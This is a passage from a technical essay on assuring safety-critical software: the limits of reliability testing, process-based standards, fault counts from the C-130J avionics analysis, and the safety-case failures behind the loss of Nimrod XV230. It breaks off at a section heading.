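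But those hours came from other uses. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. Engineers enter this mode with a particular combination of inputs, and the old logs would probably leave such sessions out. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, however long it ran elsewhere without trouble. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

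Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the old and new inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all experience from using the software elsewhere. SW01 is more practical because it lets the supplier argue that the test traffic resembles real traffic.

The rule makes other assumptions too:

- Someone detects every failure, including any that another failure hides.
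- The software starts each run from a known state, or the testers account for what it remembers.
- The chance of failure stays constant, so nobody changes the software or its surroundings.
- One test result does not affect the next.

Salako and Muhammad warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that small departures from the last assumption can make a large difference. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, whose log counts failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. An assessor who uses such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

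*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that AI systems need representative tests too. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding unseen failures in these systems, but the method does not account for how much harm each failure would cause.

### Why a billion hours is out of reach

The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If a critical system met the target, the fleet would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

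Butler and Finelli use a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. Ten copies, which they consider the most that budgets usually allow, would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would reduce it to 114 years.

Developers normally fix faults as they find them, and one way to estimate future reliability is to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

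Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that show up often tend to be found first. Developers soon have only rare faults left to find, and fixing each of those improves the software less. In data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at one point, and about 70 times the average once the average had nearly quadrupled. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

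For SW01, Penny and colleagues put the practical limit of convincing testing at an average of about 100,000 hours between failures. The table above suggests that this is about right for a supplier who can run 100 copies and rather generous for one who has only a few. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to being credited with a universal limit, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results are correct.

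### A 20-year fault that appears every four months

A fault too rare to find in testing can still be common in service. In *Experience with static analysis*, a talk to a working group on dependable computing, Stroud (2026) describes one in an industrial control system. A timer has to copy the time from a clock, but the processor can copy only half of the number at once. If the clock ticks over between the two halves, the copy is wrong. Someone copying a clock by hand would make the same mistake if they wrote down the minutes at 1:59 and the hour at 2:00, which would give 2:59.

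The low half of the clock returns to zero every 65.536 seconds, and the copy goes wrong only if that reset falls within a particular 100-nanosecond window.

```
Chance per reading:      0.0000001 s / 65.536 s ≈ 1.5 in a billion
At one reading a second: once in 655 million seconds ≈ 20.8 years
With 60 devices:         20.8 years / 60 ≈ 4 months
```

The result depends on Stroud's assumption of one reading a second. At ten readings a second, a single device would go wrong about once every two years.

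Testing one device for a year would have only about a 5% chance of exposing this fault. Testing all 60 for a year would have about a 94% chance, if somebody noticed the wrong time. An outcome rule must also state whether it counts failures per device or across the whole plant. At one failure in 20.8 years, or about 182,000 hours, each device would satisfy a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, but the fault would still occur about three times a year in a plant with 60 devices.

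### Why regulators fall back on process

Regulators cannot check before a product enters service whether it meets a target of one failure in a billion hours. A target that testers can check may be far too lax for an aircraft. Most standards for critical software avoid this problem by setting requirements for how developers work.

An early edition of DO-178, the civil aviation software standard, set no numerical limit for software errors. It explained, in a passage Littlewood and Strigini quote, that its drafters had looked at ways of estimating the probability of such errors and found none that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini find this unsatisfactory because the aircraft still needs a very low failure rate, and good practice does not show that the software has one.

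IEC 61508 is more confusing. It recommends methods and also assigns a range of failure rates to each integrity level, but a supplier doesn't have to show that the software achieves the corresponding rate, which Ladkin and Littlewood find odd. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about what reliability a supplier could claim from following the recommended methods.

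In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate. Good tools and methods make reliable software more likely, but nobody can work out a failure rate from them. DO-178B warned engineers not to treat its software levels as failure rates. Habli and colleagues also cite McDermid, who questioned the assumption that stricter levels produce fewer failures. The data on faults, which the next section examines, were not conclusive, however.

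Even a development method's perfect record gives only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced an ultra-reliable product each of the n times it has been used. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the method should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92%. To reach 99%, the method would need 98 successes in a row, and it takes a long time to establish that even one product is ultra-reliable. The calculation also generously assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones.

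Goal-based rules do not avoid the problem. According to Habli and colleagues, Def Stan 00-56 also said that suppliers should define numerical integrity requirements for complex electronics. Habli and colleagues propose that suppliers make an argument about the product itself. A missile supplier, for example, might argue that two different software components must both fail before the missile can launch too early, and then support the claim about each component with tests and analysis. This gives a regulator better reasons to believe the product is safe than a list of completed procedures does. But Habli and colleagues concede that the software engineer can rarely confirm that the product meets its numerical target.

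A process rule may require too little of a supplier that can measure its software's reliability. Ashmore (2014), writing from the Ministry of Defence's own laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore expects standards to leave measurement out because it is not practical for every system, so a supplier that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

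### Getting by with less testing

One objection to the 3/t rule is that an assessor usually knows something about the software beforehand. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) starts from how confident the assessor is that the software has no faults. The calculation below uses p for that confidence and q for the fraction of flights on which faulty software fails.

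```
Chance of n flights without failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n
```

The chance that the software completes n flights without failing never falls below p, the probability that it is faultless, however large n becomes. An assessor who is 99% confident that the software is faultless can therefore be at least 99% confident that it will never fail on any flight.

The conclusion then depends mostly on p. Testing alone does little to raise it, since Littlewood and Strigini show that 1,000 hours of testing can justify expecting a million hours without failure only if the assessor more or less believed this before testing began. A long development record is not enough either, as the 98 successes show. Rushby's approach is still useful because it requires the assessor to state this belief, so that other people can ask what it is based on.

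Rushby also uses field data, in stages. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet may make a billion flights over its lifetime. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then provide evidence for the next six months, with a larger fleet. Rushby argues that this explains how civil aviation certification works. The first passengers bear more of the uncertainty than later ones. The same approach could suit other products that can be introduced gradually, but it works poorly for software that its maker updates every few weeks or releases to everyone on the same day.

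Proof and static analysis are better suited to rare faults, because an engineer can find an error in the code without waiting for it to cause a failure. In Stroud's talk, the clock error was one of the faults that static analysis revealed in a mature, widely used product. But a proof can rest on a wrong specification, like that of the wind alarm that ignored gusts. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no real problem simple enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. By 2011 they thought the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much a proof should raise p.

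The remaining option is to design the system so that no single program has to be so reliable. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it should fail only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours.

Separately written versions of a program usually don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are difficult, and different teams make mistakes on the same ones. Testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose that two of a system's three versions fail together once in 100,000 hours.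 A year's test would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

A backup that works differently and is simple enough to check thoroughly is likely to be a better safeguard than another version of the same program. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The protection system at the Sizewell B power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. If software at that limit were one part of such a system, the rest would have to work on at least 999 of every 1,000 occasions when the software failed. This is still difficult to show, but engineers can test the rest of the system by switching the software off.

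## Do prescribed techniques make software safer?

Some of the techniques that Def Stan 00-55 required find faults, including dangerous ones. Nobody has shown that requiring them prevents accidents, because safety-critical software fails too rarely to compare accident rates. Researchers have mostly counted faults in the code instead. The best-known count comes from the C-130J, a transport aircraft that the Ministry of Defence bought from Lockheed in the 1990s.

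### Counting faults in the C-130J

The C-130J puts new avionics in the airframe of the older Hercules. The avionics depend on many safety-critical programs from different suppliers. *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification* (Granville and Harrison, 1998) reports that the ministry ordered an outside assessment of this software before taking delivery of the aircraft. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) draws lessons from the ministry's use of static analysis on military avionics. Andy German, whose team at the defence company QinetiQ advised the ministry on certification, then published an expanded article with the figures in the journal CrossTalk (2003).

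The analysts used software tools to check the order in which instructions could execute, look for variables that a program might use before giving them a value, and work out algebraically what each path through the code would calculate. They also read the code, and German reports that reading found about 60% of the anomalies, more than any other technique. Proving code against a mathematical specification was the most rigorous method, but an analyst could cover only about five lines a day. A typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, so proving all of it would take one analyst 100,000 working days. Independent analysis cost less than $13 million per aircraft on average, so it can't have included much proof.

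The table shows how many anomalies the analysts found per thousand lines of code.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (code generated by a tool) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (code generated by a tool) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

The worst program, written in C, had an anomaly for every two lines, or 500 per thousand lines. Some people give the maximum as 250 instead, including Martyn Thomas, the co-founder of Praxis, who quoted a range of 4 to 250 in a 2014 email discussion. The 250 probably comes from another column of German's table, which gives the number of lines per anomaly and lists 250 for SPARK, the best result.

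Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At the average rate for Ada, 500,000 lines would contain 12,500 anomalies, of which about 125 might affect safety. German does not break down the 1% by programming language, so we can't tell whether the dangerous faults were concentrated in the programs with the most anomalies.

German also compared software at DO-178B's two highest levels. Only the higher one, level A, requires tests of each condition's separate effect. The analysts found no significant difference. German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find. If so, testing each condition's separate effect, one of the most expensive techniques in the standard, adds little, at least against faults of this kind.

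### An analyst's objections

Dewi Daniels led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, which analysed about half of the software, while another company, Aerosystems, analysed the rest. In *Thorough Test Suite* (2019), Daniels recalls that time pressure forced the analysts to start before the suppliers had tested the code, most of which had not been through the full DO-178B process. Comparing levels A and B at that stage can't show whether level A's extra tests work, because nobody had finished running them on much of the software.

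Praxis, which sold the SPARK tools, gave a different account. Amey (2004), of Praxis, describes the code in *Software Quality & Fault Measurement* as "already cleared" to level A or B. Praxis Critical Systems' brochure *SPARK* also puts the analysis after certification. Both accounts could be partly right, since the brochure refers to Aerosystems' work and Daniels accepts that some of the software may have completed the process. But Daniels was there, and had little reason to play down a result that favoured the SPARK tools, having worked on them before the project and for Praxis after it.

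Praxis also claims in the brochure that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of Ada code, which had a tenth of the errors of C. German's averages show smaller gaps. Ada had about six times as many anomalies as SPARK, and C had from about as many as Ada to nearly seven times as many.

Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, also objects to what the analysts counted, and recalls about seven categories of defect, from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in supporting documents. A supplier with sound code but careless technical writers could therefore get a bad score.

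Daniels personally analysed the worst program and found that its code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements. Lockheed cancelled the contract and bought the part elsewhere. It is hard to blame C for a design that departs from the requirements. Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite*, raises the same problem with the best program, which was written in SPARK, and asks whether the language or the programmers were better. The best C program had half as many anomalies per line as the average Ada program, and the best Ada program did almost as well as the SPARK one.

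Despite these objections, Daniels thinks the ranking is clear, with SPARK well ahead of the average Ada program and Ada well ahead of C. The ranking describes these programs fairly, but it is weak evidence about the languages because the SPARK figure comes from a single program. The variation between suppliers is probably more useful to a regulator. The analysts looked only at software for the two highest levels of the same standard, on the same aircraft, yet the worst program had 125 times as many anomalies per line as the best. The comparison of levels A and B should be discarded.

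### Lockheed's results with SPARK

Lockheed, with help from Praxis, wrote the SPARK program that ran the aircraft's mission computer. According to Praxis Critical Systems, the ministry chose the C-130J after software design had begun and asked for extensive static analysis, and Lockheed learned of SPARK while looking for a way to provide it. The ministry's insistence on static analysis therefore changed how an American manufacturer wrote its software.

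Chapman reports that Lockheed saved 80% of its budget for level A's coverage tests. The code reached those tests with less than a tenth of the usual density of faults, and programmers wrote SPARK almost as fast as ordinary Ada. Before switching to SPARK, engineers had searched for about 30 person-days on a test rig for a fault in how one function used its data, without finding it. The SPARK tool found it with about an hour's work. Lockheed got these results using only the tool's basic checks, without proofs.

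Chapman worked for Praxis but concedes that SPARK "cannot take all the credit". Lockheed already had mature development processes, and it wrote its requirements as tables that state the correct output for every combination of inputs. A hypothetical table for a wing heater might look like this:

| Ice detected | Air temperature | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | High |
| No | 5 °C or below | Low |
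| No | Above 5 °C | Off |

An engineer can check that the rows cover every case and never conflict. Each row can also be turned into a test, and the boundary at 5 °C provides a few more. Programmers can copy the table into the code as a condition and use a tool to prove that the code meets it. A team that works this carefully would probably write good software in most languages.

The fault on the test rig is the best evidence for SPARK itself, because the engineers missed it with one method and found it with another. The broader figures in the brochure are harder to interpret, because no similar team did the same work without SPARK. Praxis lists a fourfold rise in productivity over comparable earlier programmes and another fourfold rise on Lockheed's next aircraft, for which the company reused some code.

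Other developers have produced good software in C. Ladkin (2005) reports that Les Hatton achieved about 0.24 failures per thousand executable lines with a strict set of procedures called Safer C. The year before, Ladkin and three other specialists, including Thomas and Amey, had agreed that developers who followed good practice delivered software with fewer than one defect per thousand lines. These figures show that a regulator who required SPARK would exclude some careful developers. They don't show that Safer C is better than SPARK, because they cover delivered software and the analysts of the C-130J counted much more than failures. Careless developers might not benefit much from a SPARK requirement, as with the control system whose developers put off converting to SPARK until after testing.

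### Where the integrity tables come from

Many standards contain tables of techniques to use at each integrity level. *Software Safety Arguments* observes that engineers then appeal mainly to the standard to show that software is fit for use. This is reasonable only if the techniques for higher levels produce safer software. Critics object that committees filled in these tables by agreement, with little experimental evidence. For example, railway experts relied on their own judgement when they linked the strictest level to a rate of one dangerous failure in 100 million to a billion hours.

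The entry for formal methods in IEC 61508 would be hard to test, because researchers would need many similar projects that differed only in whether they used formal methods, and then enough years of service to count the dangerous failures. Counting faults in the code would be quicker. The C-130J study came close to testing one real entry, level A's extra coverage tests, but the analysts started too early.

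Agreement among experts is still some evidence that a technique works, because they have seen which techniques catch faults, but it also depends on who sits on the committee. In *Collected stopgap measures*, Ladkin recalls that in 2010 most members of a German working group on IEC 61508 opposed including any assurance based on formal methods. One was sure that a standard logic for proving programs could not work, although engineers had already used it successfully. By October 2016 the group had agreed to propose an international project on formal methods, nearly 20 years after Praxis had proved most of SHOLIS.

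The US National Research Council committee report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found little evidence for certification. Some developers claimed extraordinary dependability because they had followed a particular process, which the report called "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It concluded that regulators cannot ensure dependable software by mandating processes, even if those processes work well in some situations, and that developers should instead have to present evidence about each system.

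The committee nevertheless thought highly of avionics software, which has an excellent safety record under DO-178B. It suggested that much of the standard's benefit may come from the safety culture that its strict rules encourage. If so, a prescribed technique could make software safer by getting engineers used to working carefully, even if it found few faults directly. But another industry could copy the rules without getting that benefit.

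The committee uses computer security as a contrasting case. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, has seven levels, and the top three require formal specification. The National Research Council reports that nearly all commercial products go no higher than the fourth. Vendors typically hire a contractor to write the necessary documents after the product is built, and they can often leave troublesome features out of the version being evaluated. The council calls security certification a "dismal failure". Formal methods can hardly have caused that failure, since most vendors chose levels that did not require them.

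### A specification that left out the failure

According to the National Research Council, only a tiny proportion of software failures occur because the code departs from its specification. Far more come from mistakes in the requirements. In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway examine an incident in which both kinds of mistake played a part.

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth, in Australia, when its instruments warned the crew that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. The aircraft pitched up and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots before the crew regained control and returned to Perth. The cause was a unit that measured the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers:

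1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed and began to give high readings. The software stopped using it.
2. The unit stored a record of the failure, but because of a software fault it did not check this record after a restart. Other functions hid the fault until a later version of the software exposed it.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed too, and the software started using accelerometer 5 again.

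The software complied with DO-178B, but its developers had tested it against a specification that did not cover a failure followed by a restart and a second failure. Level A's coverage requirements would not necessarily have revealed the omission, because coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the existing code. Testing would have found the fault only if somebody had thought to try that sequence.

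A proof might have found it more easily, if an engineer had written down the right property.

```
To prove:  the software never uses a sensor
           that it has recorded as failed
```

The engineer would not have needed to imagine the whole sequence, because the proof would have failed at the restart. But someone would still have had to think of the property to prove, and a rule that requires proof can't guarantee that anyone will.

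Two safeguards reduced the effect of the fault. One compared the readings with those from a second unit. The other, which engineers had considered unnecessary during analysis and testing, chose a middle value when readings conflicted. The manufacturer later reviewed how the software would handle many other combinations of hardware failures. Johnson and Holloway explain that when regulators certify a process, a failure in one product casts doubt on every other product developed the same way. Overlooked combinations may also become harder to spot as aircraft systems interact more. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) identifies this growing interaction as one of the main challenges for certification.

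### What became of the required methods

By 2003, when Def Stan 00-55 was still in force, most military aircraft projects had not adopted formal methods. According to German, this was because some aircraft then entering service dated from the late 1970s, when there were few suitable tools, while newer projects had short deadlines and used many off-the-shelf components, for which civil authorities did not require formal methods. The ministry's analysts therefore examined finished code. German considered this the only reasonable option, but more expensive than analysis during development.

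Similar mathematics has since reached many more programmers through static analysis tools. Stroud, in the May 2026 talk that described the clock fault, argues that these tools have "industrialised formal methods" because programmers can use them without being mathematicians. The analysts who found that fault reviewed their tool's findings in stages:

| Stage | Issues left |
|---|---|
| Output of the tool | 2,462 |
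| Significant after a first review | 95 |
| Separate issues after combining duplicates | 13 |
| Final recommendations | 8 |

The final eight findings came from 120,499 lines of code, or 0.07 per thousand lines. Six were race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of events, so ordinary tests could easily have missed them. The tool's first output was about 15 findings per thousand lines. The analysts reduced that rate by a factor of more than 200 just by deciding which findings mattered, which is a bigger difference than the one between the best and worst programs in German's table. Stroud's 0.07 therefore can't fairly be compared with SPARK's 4 on the C-130J. The 0.07 also leaves out any faults that the tool missed.

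Stroud stresses that the review takes knowledge and skill, and that analysts need the supplier's help to understand what unfamiliar code is for. Proofs are also becoming easier to produce, because AI systems now write proofs that a computer can check. The checker examines every step, so engineers don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof, but they still have to get the specification right.

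Def Stan 00-55 was mostly early, rather than wrong, about static analysis and proof of code. SHOLIS showed that a capable team could do the work in 1996, but the tools were slow and few suppliers had the skills. The ministry's demands also created some of the market for better tools, as Lockheed's adoption of SPARK suggests. However, a supplier that had to buy those skills in 1991 paid a high price because it was among the first to need them, and the ministry had no data showing that the software would be safer.

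There was less evidence to support the standard's requirement that all safety-critical software use the most mathematical techniques. On military aircraft, people reading the code found most of the anomalies, and the Boeing software needed a better specification before more rigorous checks could help. The evidence available by 2003 would have better supported requiring independent review and static analysis, with proof for small critical functions.

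By then the tools had also improved. German noted that SPARK's tools could analyse an average safety-critical avionics program within a lunch break. The ministry withdrew 00-55 two years later, just as some of its requirements were becoming practical to meet. Keeping the standard would not have solved the problem of software supplied without its source code.

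## Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Writing one could help engineers notice hazards, or it could persuade them that a dangerous system is safe, and few researchers have tested which happens more often. In the best-known example, the Ministry of Defence had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft by 2005 that classed the risk of a particular fire as tolerable. In 2006 such a fire killed all 14 people aboard a Nimrod.

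### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO troops in southern Afghanistan and had recently refuelled in flight when alarms warned the crew of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the cabin lost pressure within a minute, and a crew member soon reported flames behind the engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning. The crew could not have put out the fire, because they could not reach that part of the fuselage and it had no automatic fire suppression.

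Investigators concluded that fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, the cross-feed duct, in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay compartment. The manufacturers had introduced the danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system that used the same hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The fuel most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in again through the joints, which would mean that nothing on the aircraft had broken. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. BAE Systems, which had inherited responsibility for the design, said the cause would "never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

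The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger. His report was *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers, and worked in ministry offices with some ministry staff. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington nevertheless has no doubt that the review was independent, given its conclusions and the fact that Haddon-Cave named the people he blamed.

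### What happened to hazard H73

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems had started one for the Nimrod the year before, and work continued until 2005. The company carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

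Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which describes how the fatal hazard got past all three organisations:

1. BAE Systems listed the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct as hazard H73, but left it "open" and "unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work.
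2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
3. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting. It later approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully either. It signed off the work, then graded the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable.

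According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

The analysis had therefore identified the danger from the duct, but the process failed when people had to assess it. They also relied on false information. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, describes the errors below in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*.

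| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
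| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational Nimrods had a leak about once a fortnight |

A leak every fortnight is 26 a year. At the rate estimated in the safety case, 26 leaks would take 26 million flying hours, or about 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop for a year. The estimate may have covered only the couplings near the duct, which would make the discrepancy smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

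Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected much of this table. But according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

People involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Ladkin and Littlewood warn against the same mistake with software. The Nimrod had its permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time, and the RAF began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s, so many of the earlier flights were poor evidence about fuel overflowing during refuelling. There was also a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod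 while the safety case was still unfinished.

The people who signed off the safety case were also under pressure to do other things. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review*, which covers 1998 to 2006, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, reorganise repeatedly and support operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was attempting too much with too few people, but the warning was dismissed at a ministry meeting as "crew-room level" comment. Haddon-Cave thinks the pressure partly explains the failures of those who signed off the safety case but does not excuse them.

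It is hard to say how much blame belongs to safety cases as a method. The Nimrod's design flaws were much older than its safety case, and Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He later called safety cases "invaluable". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is therefore a little too strong in stating that the accident report cited their use as a major contributor to the accident. But the Nimrod's safety case probably did some harm of its own by reassuring people. A reader who believed that the compartment had a fire suppression system had less reason to ask how a fire might start there.

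### The reforms

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk. He said the cases should be short and easy to understand. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them instead of paying contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government promised a new military aviation authority and changes to its relationship with industry. The government set up the authority in April 2010.

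The new name did not catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority still requires an "air system safety case". The authority makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, whereas Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each case. The authority's arrangement is probably better, since a regulator that owns a case has less reason to challenge it.

Some of the old problems remained after the reforms. The authority found in its audits that people still understood safety cases poorly, and it complained that too many were stores of evidence with no argument to connect it. The authority commissioned outside research and revised its rules in response to the resulting 2016 report.

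Similar problems had appeared before Nimrod. Lord Cullen, whose report on Piper Alpha led to compulsory safety cases offshore, also ran the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. According to Haddon-Cave, Cullen heard that the railways' safety cases were becoming bureaucratic, that operators relied too much on consultants to write them, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

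### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the method itself is part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. An engineer who sets out to write that argument is prone to confirmation bias and may overlook evidence that the system is unsafe.

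Suppose an engineer has to support the claim that fuel is unlikely to leak near a hot pipe. The engineer finds an old estimate of one leak in a million hours, cites it and looks no further. An engineer who had to explain how fuel could reach the pipe would be more likely to ask the mechanics.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases are written to argue that an aircraft is safe when they should examine what might make it unsafe. He was also wary of diagrams of safety arguments, because the top box usually contains the conclusion that the system is safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

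Regulators may be vulnerable too. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's view that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it. In her view, the regulator should be their adversary. Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs are not badly affected by the same bias. Those engineers work with prescriptive standards, but they also read evidence from a company that wants approval.

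Ladkin's question points to the comparison that matters, which is between two kinds of regulation. A message in another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), restates Leveson's claim in those terms. People are supposedly more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe if they have to argue for it than if they apply specific safety measures and tick them off. The writer accepts that this may be true of the American oil industry, but doubts that confirmation bias is the reason. According to another message in the same discussion, good assessors work the same way under both kinds of rule, and some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the choice of regime may matter less than Leveson thinks. Its writer also blames a prescriptive standard, IEC 61508, for encouraging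 bias through its weak requirements for software that a company wants to reuse.

Defenders also propose remedies, most obviously independent challenge. The Military Aviation Authority considers it essential that somebody objectively tests the claims and assumptions in a safety case. It draws on a January 2008 article by Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, who warned that even where people can write a safety case, the skills needed to criticise one are often missing. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but the adviser had not read the reports. The ministry could easily have checked by asking QinetiQ which hazards were still open.

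A second remedy is to record evidence against the safety case. Since 2004, Def Stan 00-56 has required contractors to look for data that might refute their claims. The Nimrod had plenty of such data, including the regular leaks, the burst duct and earlier occasions when fuel had escaped during refuelling and got back into the fuselage. Kelly and John McDermid, also at York, recommended that a safety case argue "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". This might help, because the writer then has to list the risks and say what controls them. But one of the controls that the Nimrod safety case listed for the fire risk did not exist.

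The third is to develop the safety case alongside the design, as Bishop and Bloomfield advised. If an early safety case shows that fuel could drip onto a hot pipe, the designer can still move the pipe. Kelly calls a safety case "apologetic" when developers write it for a finished product, making the best argument they can from the available evidence. The Nimrod was designed three decades before this advice appeared. For old aircraft, McDermid and Kelly thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that the designers should have written. They recommended starting from how crews use the aircraft now and looking for the risks that most need attention.

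These remedies explain how to write a good safety case, but they do not show that most companies will write one. Kelly also warned that safety cases can become prescriptive when engineers work through a standard clause by clause or reuse an old argument until every case in an industry looks the same. The Civil Aviation Authority's templates carry that risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which reviews safety cases as a regulator, has found that poor ones contain assertions instead of reasoning, miss major hazards and deal badly with software.

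### The case for specific rules

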